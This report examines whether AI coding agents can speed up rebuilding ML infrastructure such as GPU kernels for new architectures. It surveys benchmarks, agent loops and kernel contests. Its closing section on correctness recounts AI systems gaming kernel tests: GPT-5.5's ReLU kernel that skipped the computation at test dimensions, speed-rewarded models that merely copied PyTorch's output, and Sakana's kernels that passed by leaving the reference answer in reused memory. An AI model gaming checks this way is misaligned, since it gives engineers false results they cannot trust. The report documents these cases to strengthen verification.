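# Can AI coding agents shorten the rebuild of machine-learning infrastructure for a new architecture?

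## What a new architecture has to rebuild, and why the delay matters

In machine learning, a model's architecture specifies which operations turn an input into an output, and in what order. Nearly all large language models today use some version of the transformer, which researchers at Google published in 2017. These models run on accelerators, which are chips for machine-learning arithmetic, such as Nvidia's and AMD's GPUs or Google's TPUs. Running a model on these chips requires a great deal of software, which engineers have spent nine years fitting to the transformer.

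A different architecture could use part of that software unchanged. The rebuild is the work of writing the rest, which would have to happen before the new architecture could train and run at scale on existing chips. Forecasts of AI depend partly on how long this takes. If it takes years, even a much better architecture would not produce a sudden jump in what AI can do, because people would see it coming. Coding agents (language models that write code, run it, read the results and revise it over many steps) may shorten the rebuild, since it consists largely of writing code.

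### The layers of software

The lowest layer of this infrastructure consists of kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, or several joined together, on an accelerator. Chip makers supply fast kernels for common operations, above all matrix multiplication. An architecture that spends most of its time multiplying large matrices can use those, but it has no ready-made kernels for whatever is new about it. Mamba, which Albert Gu and Tri Dao published in December 2023, is an example. It drops attention, the transformer operation that compares each position in a text with the others, and instead updates a fixed-size summary as it moves along the text. Ordinary code for that update was slow, so Gu and Dao wrote a special kernel. In 2024 they changed the design itself, reworking the mathematics partly to turn the work into matrix multiplication, which the chips do fastest.

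Compilers turn a high-level description of a computation into code for a particular chip. They still work well when a new architecture combines familiar operations in a new way. They help less when speed depends on finding a different algorithm that computes the same result, because a compiler applies only the rewrites its programmers thought of.

Researchers write their models in a framework, a library such as PyTorch or JAX that calls the kernels. This layer probably carries over best, because a framework can work out the gradients (how much each parameter should change to reduce the error) for almost any combination of operations it already has. The exception is a hand-written kernel, where the programmer normally has to supply the gradient calculation too. An architecture that learned by some method other than gradient descent would lose much of this benefit.

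When training one model on many chips, giving each chip its own copy of the model and a different share of the data works for nearly any architecture. So do the routines that save progress and recover from a broken machine. Code that splits the model itself across chips is harder to reuse, because the best split depends on which numbers each piece needs from the others. A transformer's attention divides into independent "heads", so engineers can put different heads on different chips, which then exchange results only a few times per layer. An architecture without similarly independent parts needs a new way to split the model.

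Data pipelines collect text, filter it, cut it into tokens and deliver it to the chips. A new architecture can reuse the text, but it may need a different pipeline if it reads raw bytes or learns mainly from video or from acting in a simulated world.

Serving software runs the finished model for its users. Its request queues and networking carry over to a new architecture, but much of modern serving code manages the transformer's cache of intermediate results, which is kept for every conversation and grows with each word. An architecture that keeps a fixed-size summary instead has no such cache. This makes serving simpler, but the techniques for sharing a cache between users need replacements.

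How much has to be rebuilt depends on how much the architecture differs from the transformer. A variant of attention might need one or two new kernels, while a design that made little use of large matrix multiplications could need work at almost every level of the infrastructure.

### What a good kernel is worth

Kernels matter because moving numbers is often slower than doing arithmetic on them. For example, a program might multiply every number in a 1 GB tensor (a block of numbers) by a constant, add another constant, and set negative results to zero. With one kernel per step, each step reads 1 GB from the chip's main memory and writes 1 GB back, for 6 GB of traffic in all. A single joined kernel reads each number once, does all three operations, and then writes the result once, for 2 GB of traffic. At 8 TB/s, roughly the memory speed of Nvidia's B200, the separate version takes 0.75 ms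 and the joined one 0.25 ms.

The arithmetic takes very little time. At two bytes per number, 1 GB holds 500 million numbers, so the three steps come to 1.5 billion operations. A chip that does 50 trillion simple operations a second finishes them in 0.03 ms.

A compiler would usually find this saving by itself, but attention is harder. For a text of 8,192 tokens, comparing every position with every other gives a table of 67 million scores, or 134 MB at two bytes each. With 32 heads that is 4.3 GB for one layer, and a plain implementation writes it to main memory and reads it back more than once. FlashAttention, which Dao and colleagues released in 2022, works through the table in small tiles and never writes the whole table to main memory. This was difficult because softmax, the step that turns a row of scores into proportions, seems to need the whole row before it can begin. FlashAttention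 avoids the problem by keeping a running maximum and a running sum, and correcting its earlier partial results as new tiles come in.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, puts the gain from FlashAttention at about 3× in some training setups and less in others. He guesses that all such tuning together might be worth 20× on fixed hardware, compared with a sufficiently crude first implementation. Many months later, with the easy gains gone, perhaps 3× would still remain. The total gain is limited because no program can use more than 100% of a chip. Byrnes, a physicist by training who now works on AI safety, says he has no experience training language models, so these numbers are rough.

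Suppose a new architecture needs a thirtieth of the arithmetic a transformer needs for the same result, but its first software runs 20 times slower than it could, while the transformer's software runs close to its maximum speed. A lab that compares the two would find a gain of 1.5×, which it could easily overlook. Once the new software is within a factor of 3 of its own maximum speed, the gain is 10×, with no change to the architecture. The faster engineers or agents improve the software, the more abrupt the gain looks from outside.

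### The argument from delay

People who doubt that a better architecture would cause a sudden jump can argue as follows.

1. A more efficient architecture could arrive in a world that already has a huge stock of accelerators, so a shortage of chips would not hold it back.
2. It cannot use those chips well until its software exists.
3. The transformer's software took years.
4. So there would be time to notice the new architecture and respond.

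A jump is conceivable only because of the stock of chips, which may matter more than one would guess. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) began with an estimate that better algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In their small-scale experiments, the main innovations accounted for less than a factor of 10. Other innovations in the literature accounted for less than another factor of 10, which leaves a factor of more than 200 to explain. According to the *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai* that announced the paper, most of the gain came from innovations whose benefits increase as training runs grow. One of these was the switch to the transformer from the LSTM, an older design that reads text one step at a time. Another architecture with that property could far outperform existing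 ones on a hundred thousand chips even if it looked unremarkable on a few.

The claim about software is true only to a degree, as the 20× and 3× figures suggest, because a lab with spare chips can run inefficient code. The conclusion also depends on an assumption missing from the list, that someone outside the company observes the rebuild. A company can do the work in private, in which case even years of engineering would give outsiders no warning.

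### Where the years went, 2017 to 2022

The transformer paper came out in June 2017 and ChatGPT in November 2022. Those five years are the natural baseline for the claim that the software took "years", but little of the early part was spent waiting for software. The original paper reports training its larger model in three and a half days on eight GPUs, and Google released code the same month. In early 2019 OpenAI trained GPT-2 in a week on 32 TPU chips for about $43,000, according to figures from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy cited in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*.

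The engineering work is easier to see in the period after models outgrew single chips. In September 2019 Nvidia's Megatron-LM split the matrices of each layer across GPUs and trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 of them. In October Microsoft's ZeRO spread the bookkeeping of training over many chips instead of copying it to each one. OpenAI published GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, in May 2020. In April 2021 the Megatron team reported 52% utilisation on 3,072 GPUs, meaning that the program achieved 52% of the chips' peak arithmetic rate. That result came a little over a year and a half after the first version, and in that time the engineers had to keep adapting to larger models and clusters.

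The timing of other advances had more to do with money or interest. For years, labs trained models that were too large for the amount of text they used, and DeepMind corrected the error only in 2022, with its Chinchilla work. Byrnes suggests that the mistake cost little until training runs became enormous, and that finding it took a series of very expensive runs. Two Nvidia researchers published the running-sum method for softmax in 2018, and it didn't require a new chip, but nobody built the rest of FlashAttention around it for another four years. Perhaps long texts were not yet a priority, or too few people knew both the mathematics and the hardware, but the kernel itself did not take four years of work.

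OpenAI released ChatGPT two and a half years after GPT-3. It spent part of that time developing methods for training models to follow instructions, and most of those methods would carry over to a new architecture.

Rebuilding did take years of calendar time, but the stretches that look like engineering were shorter, perhaps one to two years for large-scale training code and probably months for many of the individual pieces. That work also overlapped with raising money and installing chips.

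### What coding agents change

Critics of the delay argument accept this history but deny that it is a guide to the next rebuild. People wrote the transformer's software by hand, and few of them knew how to write fast kernels. Much of the work also suits an agent, which can check each attempt against a reference implementation (a slow but trusted version of the same computation) and time it to see whether it is faster. Critics can already cite a port of working software to AMD chips that took three days.

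But agents can shorten only the part of the five years that was spent on engineering. Training runs will still take just as long, and a lab will still have to decide that an unproven design is worth using its chips on. If engineering took up most of the five years, agents can address most of the delay. If other things took up most of that time, software was never the main cause of the delay, and the question is whether a new architecture would have to wait for those things again.

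In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander disputes the view that AI of human generality is far off because it needs a new paradigm. He grants that the transformer took five years to reach ChatGPT, but holds that most of that time "was spent scaling up, and we've already scaled up." He thinks a frontier lab willing to bet on a new paradigm in 2030 could quickly give it enough computing power to train models the size of a human brain. If progress with current methods stalls, he expects a few months of confusion while labs try the proposals they already have.

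That seems right about the chips. But he doesn't discuss kernels or training code, so when he says "quickly" he is assuming a short rebuild without arguing for one.

Many of the replies criticize the post's forecast of when a new paradigm will arrive. Alexander uses Lindy's law, the rule of thumb that something that has lasted nine years will last about nine more, to estimate a 25% chance of an advance as large as the transformer within three years. One reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that this is statistics with a single data point. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument about the delay after a new paradigm arrives.

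One reader argued that if scaling stalled, the economy would crash and investment in AI would fall by orders of magnitude, just when labs needed money for something new. Someone replied in the same thread that demand for existing AI would still justify more data centres. The existing chips would also survive a crash and probably be cheaper to rent, so a crash would reduce labs' willingness to switch more than their ability to. Another reader pointed out that labs would meet the limit in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, and could keep improving their old models with further training while they looked for a replacement. That reader expected a delay spread over 6 to 12 months, which is longer than Alexander's few months but much shorter than the transformer's five years.

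### Byrnes and his critics

Byrnes also expects a short delay, but for a different reason. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025) he predicts that language models will never reach superintelligence, by which he means AI that figures things out much better and faster than people in essentially every domain. He expects superintelligence to come from a different paradigm, closer to the learning algorithm of the human brain. He guesses that it will take 0 to 30 person-years of research and development to get from that paradigm's first impressive result to superintelligence. For comparison, he cites an estimate of millions of person-years from *AI 2027*, a scenario in which language models lead to superintelligence. He expects at most two years, and possibly almost no time, between the new paradigm seeming irrelevant and it reaching superintelligence.

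His account does include the rebuild, but early on. He thinks GPUs will serve the new paradigm well enough after some work on software, and he expects people to do that work while the paradigm still looks unimportant. He argues that nobody would wait a year for a training run when a few months spent speeding up and parallelising the algorithm would make it far shorter. He also notes that the five years from the first large language models in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023 included building huge data centres and training a large pool of experts in parallelisation and hardware acceleration. Both would already be in place for the next paradigm.

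Byrnes relies on the view that people who try to do something in machine learning soon get close to the best that their data and hardware allow. He reads the history of language models as mild support for that view, but says the analogy is not strong evidence. His argument does not depend on coding agents, and he classes language models with PyTorch and search engines as useful research tools.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued in reply to him that a simple core idea does not imply a short development. The core of a modern language model could be explained in a 30-page guide, yet getting from there to current systems took many years of research and development. Greenblatt expects weak versions of any new paradigm to come first, probably in combination with language models, and to need enormous amounts of computing power. He thinks that more than a year before anyone could train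 a superintelligence on a gaming GPU, someone with a much bigger cluster would have trained a system that automates large parts of AI research. This is a strong objection to the idea of a sudden jump, but a weaker defence of the delay argument, because the slow part in Greenblatt's picture is finding better algorithms and obtaining chips, and writing kernels plays little role.

Another comment in the same discussion gave a probability of about 3% to the most extreme case, in which a small team with less computing power than 32 Nvidia H100 chips goes from an unimpressive system to superintelligence in under two weeks. It gave about 10% to a sudden advance worth at least two years of ordinary AI progress, before AI can fully automate AI research. These are one person's judgments. A rebuild of a few months would rule out the two-week case but only make the other advance less sudden.

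Another objection in the thread is that several newer architectures, including Mamba, match the transformer but don't substantially exceed it, which suggests that they share a bottleneck and that most gains come from scale. Someone replied that the whole approach might have this bottleneck, so a design less like these architectures could avoid it. Such a design would also require rebuilding more of the infrastructure.

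The replies that bear most on engineering time concern how well a new architecture would fit existing hardware. One reader argued that the brain depends on a vast number of connections, many of them long-range, and that present hardware is badly suited to simulating such a network. Another expected that people could translate any new architecture into a form that runs efficiently on GPUs or TPUs, but thought this might take years if the original form was inefficient enough. Byrnes answers that people will have done this work early, but a paradigm that looks irrelevant attracts little money and few kernel specialists, so it is unclear who would do it. This is where coding agents would help his case most, although his argument doesn't rely on them, because a handful of researchers could then do tuning that used to require a specialist team.

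## How coding agents write and tune kernels

When a coding agent tunes a kernel, the software around it, called the harness, compiles and times each version, so the work can run overnight or on many chips at once without supervision.

### The loop

The process starts from a specification and a reference implementation. *FlashInfer-Bench* (Xing, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) sets out a format for both that several later experiments use. The specification lists the kernel's inputs and outputs, their number formats, and which dimensions are fixed. The reference implementation is a short PyTorch function that defines the right answer. Each kernel also comes with about 50 test inputs, which the team recorded while open models such as DeepSeek-V3 answered prompts from a collection of real chats.

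The agent writes a candidate and the harness compiles it. In Xing and colleagues' tests of models from 2025, most failures happened at this step. If the candidate compiles, the harness runs it and compares each output number y with the reference's number y_ref. A candidate passes if

|y − y_ref| ≤ a + r × |y_ref|

for every output, where a and r are small tolerances. The harness can't demand exact equality, because adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different rounding. For kernels that use 8-bit numbers, Xing and colleagues require only a set share of the outputs, such as 95%, to meet the limit.

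Next the harness times the candidate. It runs the kernel a few times to warm up the chip, then averages many timed runs while no other program uses it. A profiler such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute measures what the chip was doing, for example how long the arithmetic units waited for data. The agent reads the errors, timings and profile, then writes another version.

```
best  = reference
notes = specification, reference
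repeat until the time runs out:
    candidate = agent writes a kernel, given notes and best
    if it does not compile:
        add the compiler errors to notes; start again
    if its outputs differ from the reference:
        add the differences to notes; start again
    time and profile the candidate; add the results to notes
    if it is faster than best:
        best = candidate
return best
```

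Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe one such run in detail in *JustGoal*. They asked Claude Fable 5.1 for a kernel that computes the gradients of attention at least 1.2 times as fast as FlashAttention-4, the 2026 version of the kernel described earlier. The model could run FlashAttention-4 but not read its code, and it had to write its own tests. Its first kernel gave correct results but was about 80% slower than FlashAttention-4. Profiling showed that matrix multiplication took only about 830 of the kernel's 2,771 microseconds, so the model worked on the other steps and cut the total to 1,320 microseconds after two and a half hours.

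More than a dozen further versions gained only 3%. The model wrote small programs to measure individual parts of the chip and found that two data transfers were competing for the same buffer. Giving one of them its own buffer cut the time from 1,278 to 1,166 microseconds. Chen and colleagues later timed the new kernel and FlashAttention-4 under identical conditions and found the new one 1.27 times as fast. The run had taken four hours with no human help, and they estimate that experts usually spend weeks or months on a kernel of this quality.

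### KernelBench and its score

KernelBench, which Ouyang, Guo and colleagues published in 2025, turned kernel writing into a standard test. It has 250 tasks, each a PyTorch program for which a model must write a faster replacement. A hundred of them are single operations such as matrix multiplication, a hundred are short chains of operations, and fifty are complete models. The score is

fastₚ = (tasks where the kernel is correct and more than p times as fast as PyTorch) ÷ (all tasks)

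fast₁ is the share of tasks on which the model beat PyTorch, and fast₂ is the share on which it was more than twice as fast. In early 2025, the best models had a fast₁ below 20% when given one attempt per task.

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in May 2026 with seven newer models and five attempts per task. The best model, GPT-5.5, wrote correct kernels for at least 96% of the tasks at every level. Its fast₁ was 52% on single operations, 65% on chains and 32% on complete models. On average, its correct kernels ran at 0.88 times PyTorch's speed, but would have scored 1.43 times under the original rules. Most of the difference comes from a one-line setting, left off in the original benchmark, that lets PyTorch use the chip's fast matrix units. The rest comes from extra tests that caught kernels exploiting the original benchmark's narrow range of test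 inputs.

These results understate what agents can do, because the models could not compile, test or profile anything. PyTorch is also no longer the most informative baseline. In October 2026 Chen and colleagues compared the kernels from their JustGoal runs with the fastest open-source library kernels on Nvidia's B200 chip. The agent's kernels were faster for 8 of 10 operations, averaging between 1.14 and 2.34 times the library kernels' speed, depending on the operation. They were clearly slower on the forward pass of attention, at 0.77 times the library's speed, and very slightly slower on one other operation.

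### Variants of the loop

The simplest variant is to generate many independent attempts and keep the fastest correct one. In the original KernelBench experiments, 100 attempts per task raised DeepSeek-V3's fast₁ on chains of operations from 4% to 37%. If each attempt had a 4% chance of success on every task, 100 attempts would have solved 98% of the tasks (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). The model must therefore have had almost no chance of solving most of them, and more attempts would have helped little. Feedback was a better use of computing time. Up to ten rounds of revision, guided by error messages and profiles, raised DeepSeek-R1's fast₁ from 36% to 72% on the same kind of task.

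Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs instead of a single best one. At each step the software picks some of the better programs, has a model alter or combine them, scores the results and adds the good ones to the population. A program with an unusual design can therefore stay in the population while it is still slow, and a later change may make it the fastest.

Google DeepMind used this method in AlphaEvolve (2025), whose targets included a matrix-multiplication kernel for training Gemini. The kernel cuts large matrices into tiles. The best tile size depends on the shapes of the matrices, and engineers had written a rule for choosing it. AlphaEvolve evolved a replacement rule on half of the matrix shapes that DeepMind had collected from real use, and DeepMind checked it on the other half. The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average and shortened Gemini's training by 1%.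 DeepMind reports in its paper that the optimisation took days instead of several months of engineering, but in its announcement that it took days instead of weeks. The saving applies to tuning one part of a kernel that already worked, which is easier than writing a kernel for a new operation.

A third approach divides the work between agents with separate roles. An agent that both designs and debugs a kernel may keep patching its first design when it should start again. *ForgeKernel* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), by a largely overlapping team at Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest, gives the two jobs to different models. One plans how to divide the work across the chip and move the data, and the other writes and debugs the code. When progress stalls, the system sends the measurements back to the planning agent, which can change the design. The system also keeps notes on how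 the hardware behaves, testing each one before saving it, and reuses them for other kernels.

For one attention kernel, the planning agent proposed keeping each group of threads running through several pieces of work instead of letting it exit after one. This change gained only about 0.8%, but it let the kernel load the next piece early, which gained about another 6%. An agent looking only for quick improvements might have skipped the first change.

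ForgeKernel matched or beat expert-written libraries in 18 of 22 comparisons, with an average gain of 1.6%. The gain was small partly because the team set parity as the target in those runs. When the team then made ForgeKernel's own output the target, two more rounds made one attention kernel about 15% faster than the expert version. It is less clear how much the separate agent roles contributed. When the team stopped the planning agent from revising its plans, three test kernels became 1.6 to 3.2 percentage points slower relative to the expert versions. But that comparison used a single run per kernel, and removing a source of diagnostic information made one of the same kernels almost 18 points faster.

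Reinforcement learning changes the model itself by using test results and timings as a reward during training, so the model writes good kernels more often before any search begins. In 2025, Baronio and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model called Kevin this way, with several rounds of revision on each task. Training raised the share of correct kernels from 56% to 82%, and their mean speed from 0.53 to 1.10 times PyTorch's.

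### Commercial agents on AMD chips

Most of these experiments used Nvidia chips, but *AgentKernelArena* (Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) compared three commercial coding agents on AMD's MI300X. The researchers gave each agent 196 tasks, with a one-hour limit per task and an instruction to produce up to three successive versions, and repeated every task three times. In 24 tasks the agent had to improve a kernel written in HIP, AMD's counterpart to Nvidia's CUDA language, and in 148 it had to improve one written in Triton, a higher-level language whose compiler handles many of the details. In the other 24 it had to write a HIP kernel from scratch, given only a PyTorch program.

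The table gives the mean speedup, counting failed tasks as zero, with the geometric mean for correct kernels in brackets. The baseline is the original kernel, or PyTorch where there was none.

| Agent and model | Improve HIP | Improve Triton | PyTorch to HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.6 | 6.69× (3.31×) | 2.11× (1.30×) | 6.70× (4.53×) |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 5.37× (2.81×) | 2.00× (1.26×) | 5.30× (3.79×) |
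| Cursor, Opus 4.7 | 5.82× (2.97×) | 2.13× (1.31×) | 6.65× (4.64×) |
| Cursor, Opus 4.6 | 4.62× (2.42×) | 1.73× (1.18×) | 6.89× (4.49×) |
| Cursor, GPT-5.4 | 5.19× (2.67×) | 1.75× (1.10×) | 3.85× (2.19×) |
| Cursor, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.65× (2.15×) | 1.65× (1.04×) | 3.74× (2.76×) |
| Cursor, Composer 2 | 1.44× (1.33×) | 1.59× (1.01×) | 4.14× (3.05×) |
| Codex, GPT-5.3-Codex | 3.61× (2.28×) | 1.68× (1.06×) | 5.20× (3.79×) |

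The geometric means describe a typical task better, because a few very large gains pull up the ordinary means. The quality of the baseline matters even more. Most of the Triton kernels came from vLLM, a widely used serving program, and no agent had a geometric mean above 1.31× on the Triton tasks. Language models wrote the initial HIP kernels, and people reviewed them, so they probably left more room for improvement.

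Almost all the kernels were correct, but GPT-5.4 in Cursor failed on about 30% of the tasks that started from PyTorch. Younesian and colleagues then tested the kernels on input sizes the agents had not seen. The HIP and Triton kernels that agents had improved still worked in at least 90% of the cases where the original kernel did. For kernels written from scratch, the share fell to 60–90%, depending on the agent, often because the code assumed particular dimensions.

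A faster kernel also speeds up only its own part of a model. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports speedups of 1.6 to 6.6 times on individual kernels, but at most 1.25 times when those kernels ran in complete models.

### The FlashInfer contest

A contest at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems, tested agents against more competitors and over a longer period. Teams wrote kernels for Nvidia's B200, and the contest compared them with FlashInfer, an open-source library of kernels for running language models. Registration opened on 22 January, and teams had until 24 April to submit (MLSys, 2026). There were 245 submissions.

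The tasks covered three kinds of operation:

- A mixture-of-experts layer sends each token to a few of its many sub-networks. The kernel has to group the tokens by sub-network, do the multiplications in 8-bit numbers and put the results back in order.
- DeepSeek's sparse attention needs two kernels. An indexer scores the earlier positions in a text and picks the most relevant, and an attention kernel then works only on those.
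- Gated DeltaNet keeps a fixed-size summary of the text, much as Mamba does. It needs a prefill kernel for reading the prompt and a decode kernel for producing the reply token by token.

Gated DeltaNet is the closest of these to a new architecture, because it replaces ordinary attention.

The organisers scored each kernel by dividing the baseline's time by the kernel's time on each test input and averaging the ratios. One wrong output on any input reduced the score to zero. If an operation needed two kernels, its score was the average of their scores. Shui, Ma and colleagues (2026), who entered for Baidu, give this formula in *Harness Engineering for LLM-Driven GPU Kernel Generation* and describe the baseline as FlashInfer's own kernel. Shin, Jang and colleagues (2026), who also entered, cite a contest FAQ in *Technical Report* that says the Gated DeltaNet baseline was a simpler reference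 program.

A high score on Gated DeltaNet therefore may not mean that a kernel was faster than FlashInfer. Shin and colleagues' entry scored 1.58×, but in an additional official test its decode kernel ran at about 0.80 times FlashInfer's speed. The team had tuned the kernel using misleading measurements from rented cloud GPUs, where it appeared to be almost twice as fast as FlashInfer.

Teams could enter in either of two modes, and the organisers ranked each mode separately. In the full-agent mode, the agent had to produce the kernel by itself, and the team had to publish scripts that reproduced it. In the agent-assisted mode, people could help the agent.

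The University of Washington's team came first in the full-agent ranking for Gated DeltaNet, second in the agent-assisted ranking for the same operation, and third in the full-agent ranking for sparse attention. The rankings were separate, so these places don't show which of the team's Gated DeltaNet kernels was faster, although its members describe the agent-assisted one as finishing behind the fully automatic one. Scores can be compared for the mixture-of-experts kernel, where *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports an official 1.71× for a kernel its agent system generated, slightly above the best agent-assisted score of 1.68×.

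### What people contributed

*SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents wrote every line of the Washington team's kernels. The team used Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 and Codex with GPT-5.5 interchangeably. The agents first wrote a correct version in Triton, then translated it to CUDA and used the profiler to improve it. For the agent-assisted entry, people chose what to work on next and told the agent, usually in one sentence, for example to use the chip's matrix units or look at a particular counter in the profile. They never opened the source code. For the full-agent entries, the agent also chose the strategy, although people had set up the workflow and given it a library of GPU programming advice.

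Baidu's team did much more. They built the evaluation software, wrote detailed optimisation instructions and collected good existing kernels for the agents to adapt. When progress stopped, they changed the model or the programming language, or had several agents debate the problem. They also decided which kernels to keep. The agents, mainly GPT-5.3-Codex and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote the code and interpreted the profiles.

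The team also made kernels without this help and timed both sets itself under the contest's protocol. The table gives mean times in microseconds.

| Kernel | Test inputs | With expert direction | Agent alone | FlashInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture of experts | 19 | 286 | 1,743 | 464 |
| Sparse attention, indexer | 128 | 6.9 | 32.7 | 124 |
| Sparse attention, attention | 23 | 11.2 | 22.8 | 332 |
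| Gated DeltaNet, decode | 54 | 6.2 | 8.4 | 6.9 |
| Gated DeltaNet, prefill | 100 | 52 | 689 | 712 |

Expert-directed kernels were faster than agent-alone kernels in all five cases, by factors of 1.35 to 13. Shui and colleagues conclude that people's suggestions, reference code and knowledge of the workload are still critical. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the agent-alone kernels came from a different program, an evolutionary search called LoongFlow, which evaluated 10 to 40 candidates per kernel. For three of the five kernels, the last candidate was the fastest, so a longer search might well have narrowed the gap.

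The biggest difference was on Gated DeltaNet's prefill kernel, where success depended on changing the algorithm. The obvious program updates the summary one token at a time, and each update must wait for the previous one. Shin and colleagues, working with agents in the assisted mode, kept this structure. Their local improvements made early versions about 16 times faster before progress slowed, and the final kernel averaged 239 microseconds.

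The first- and third-placed teams in that ranking reported times of about 61 and 52 microseconds. They divided the text into chunks and rearranged the mathematics so that most of the work within each chunk became matrix multiplication. The third-placed team's times are identical to Baidu's, so the two are presumably the same entry. Having people involved was not enough to find the better algorithm, since Shin and colleagues had people involved too.

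### Agents without direction

By October 2026 an agent working alone could beat a contest kernel at this operation. In another of the JustGoal runs, Claude Fable 5.1 worked on Gated DeltaNet's prefill for a batch of long texts. It could run a contest kernel that took 125 microseconds, but could not read its code. The model began with a Triton kernel that took 302 microseconds, then switched to CUDA and reached 165 after 1.3 hours. After 4.2 hours it concluded that this design was close to a limit of the chip's memory and rebuilt the kernel around the B200's newest matrix instructions. The first rebuilt version was slower, at 235 microseconds, but the model passed the contest kernel after 6.2 hours and finished at about 96 microseconds after 8.9 hours.

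The choice of model strongly affected how fast the kernels ran. Chen and colleagues gave the same short prompt to three Claude models for 12 combinations of operation and input size. They compared the results with contest kernels for three operations and with FlashAttention-4 for the fourth. On average, Claude Opus 4.8's kernels ran at 0.51 times the speed of these baselines, Opus 5's at 0.67 times and Fable 5.1's at 1.18 times. Fable 5.1 averaged 1.12 times when the team gave it a reconstruction of a specialised harness from MIT, with a fixed workflow and notes drawn from production code. In a smaller test on three kernels, telling the model to use Nvidia's profiler made the results 19% to 30% faster.

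The contest task was harder, however, because each kernel had to handle every test input, while these runs produced a separate kernel for each input size. When one run had to cover all the sizes, Fable 5.1 fell to 0.71 times the opponents' speed with the short prompt and 0.97 times with the MIT harness. This slowdown matters more for serving, where request lengths vary constantly, than for training, where a lab can use the same few input sizes for weeks. A lab could tune a kernel for each of those sizes in parallel, and each run in these experiments was limited to 24 hours.

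## Checking that generated kernels are correct and fit for use

An agent-written kernel saves time only if engineers can trust it. A bad kernel can pass the comparison with the reference implementation, or appear faster in the timing harness than it is. An agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the best-scoring one is also quite likely to find, by chance, any weakness in the tests.

### Inputs and tolerances

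KernelBench tests kernels on random numbers between 0 and 1. One of its tasks is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that returned its input unchanged whenever the input had the test's dimensions. The test contained no negative numbers, so the output was correct, and the kernel scored 374 times PyTorch's speed. For any other dimensions it ran a proper ReLU, so varying only the dimensions would not have exposed the trick. Zhang and colleagues caught it by repeating the test with the inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1. These extra tests affected 14% of the benchmark's tasks.

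Ordinary bugs can do the opposite and appear only at dimensions the test doesn't cover. Bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in machine learning, can represent only even numbers between 256 and 512. If a kernel adds up ones in this format, the total stops at 256 because 257 rounds back to 256. A test on rows of 200 ones would pass, but a row of 4,000 ones would give 256 instead of 4,000.

Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, tested a way to catch errors that a check at one fixed size misses. The test set had 24 kernels, 9 of them with such errors planted. Comparing each kernel's outputs on randomly varied inputs with a 64-bit reference caught all 9 bad kernels and rejected none of the 15 good ones. The method also gave the same results on five kinds of GPU for a slightly larger set of kernels. Because Sarkar planted the errors, the experiment doesn't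 measure how often models make them.

The tolerance has to allow for harmless rounding, so a kernel with large errors can pass when the correct outputs are small. For example, softmax over 8,192 numbers between 0 and 1 produces proportions that add up to 1, so they average about 0.00012, and none can exceed 0.0004. A kernel that returned only zeros would pass with both tolerances set to 0.001, the values Zhang and colleagues used for 32-bit numbers. Choosing a tolerance for each operation and number format, as in Sarkar's experiment, can avoid this.

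### Timing

The CPU launches a kernel on the GPU and moves on, so a timer that doesn't wait for the GPU to finish measures only the launch. A program can also start part of its work in a second queue that the timer doesn't watch. *MusaCoder* (2026) lists this among the known ways to cheat a kernel benchmark, along with changing the benchmark's settings.

Sometimes the timing is accurate but no new kernel does the computation. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes six tricks that appeared when researchers trained a model with speed as the reward. In one, the program called PyTorch's own operation and passed the result through a custom kernel that only copied it. The researchers looked for these tricks by analysing which parts of the code could run and by having a language model read the program.

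Unfair comparisons can also arise from ordinary features of the software. In *Achieving Extreme Efficiency through Specialized GPU Kernel Generation*, Li, Khudia and Jin describe several from building Proteus, a kernel generator, at Databricks. One candidate looked fast because it reused compiled code left over from an earlier attempt. Another recorded a series of GPU launches and replayed them as one unit, while the baseline made each launch separately. The team now clears leftover state, checks timings with more than one timer, hides some input sizes from the agent, and flags any speedup too large for the chip's memory and arithmetic limits.

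They also time the best kernels again before building on them, because picking the fastest of many candidates favours lucky measurements. If an agent times 100 equally fast kernels and each measurement has a random error of about 2%, the one with the fastest time will typically look about 5% faster than it is. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026), 22 kernels by GPT-5.6 passed full verification, with a median speedup of 1.235 times. The researchers could not reproduce three other claimed speedups when they timed those kernels again.

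### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known failure of a kernel test came in February 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced a system that translated PyTorch programs into CUDA and then improved them by evolutionary search. The company advertised speedups of 10 to 100 times. In *The AI CUDA Engineer*, Lange, Prasad and colleagues (2025) reported a much smaller median speedup of 1.52 times on the 186 of KernelBench's 250 tasks where the system's kernels were at least as fast as PyTorch, with gains of 50 times or more on a few operations. They also released more than 17,000 kernels, which they described as verified.

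Within days, outside readers tested some of the kernels and found that the most impressive ones did not perform the computation. According to their reconstruction, the harness had computed the correct answer with the reference program and then released the memory that held it. The generated kernel received the same block of memory for its output. If it wrote nothing there, the correct answer was still in place when the harness checked the result. Sakana acknowledged that its system had bypassed the correctness check in some cases and had exploited other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. The company tightened the tests and said it would revise the paper.

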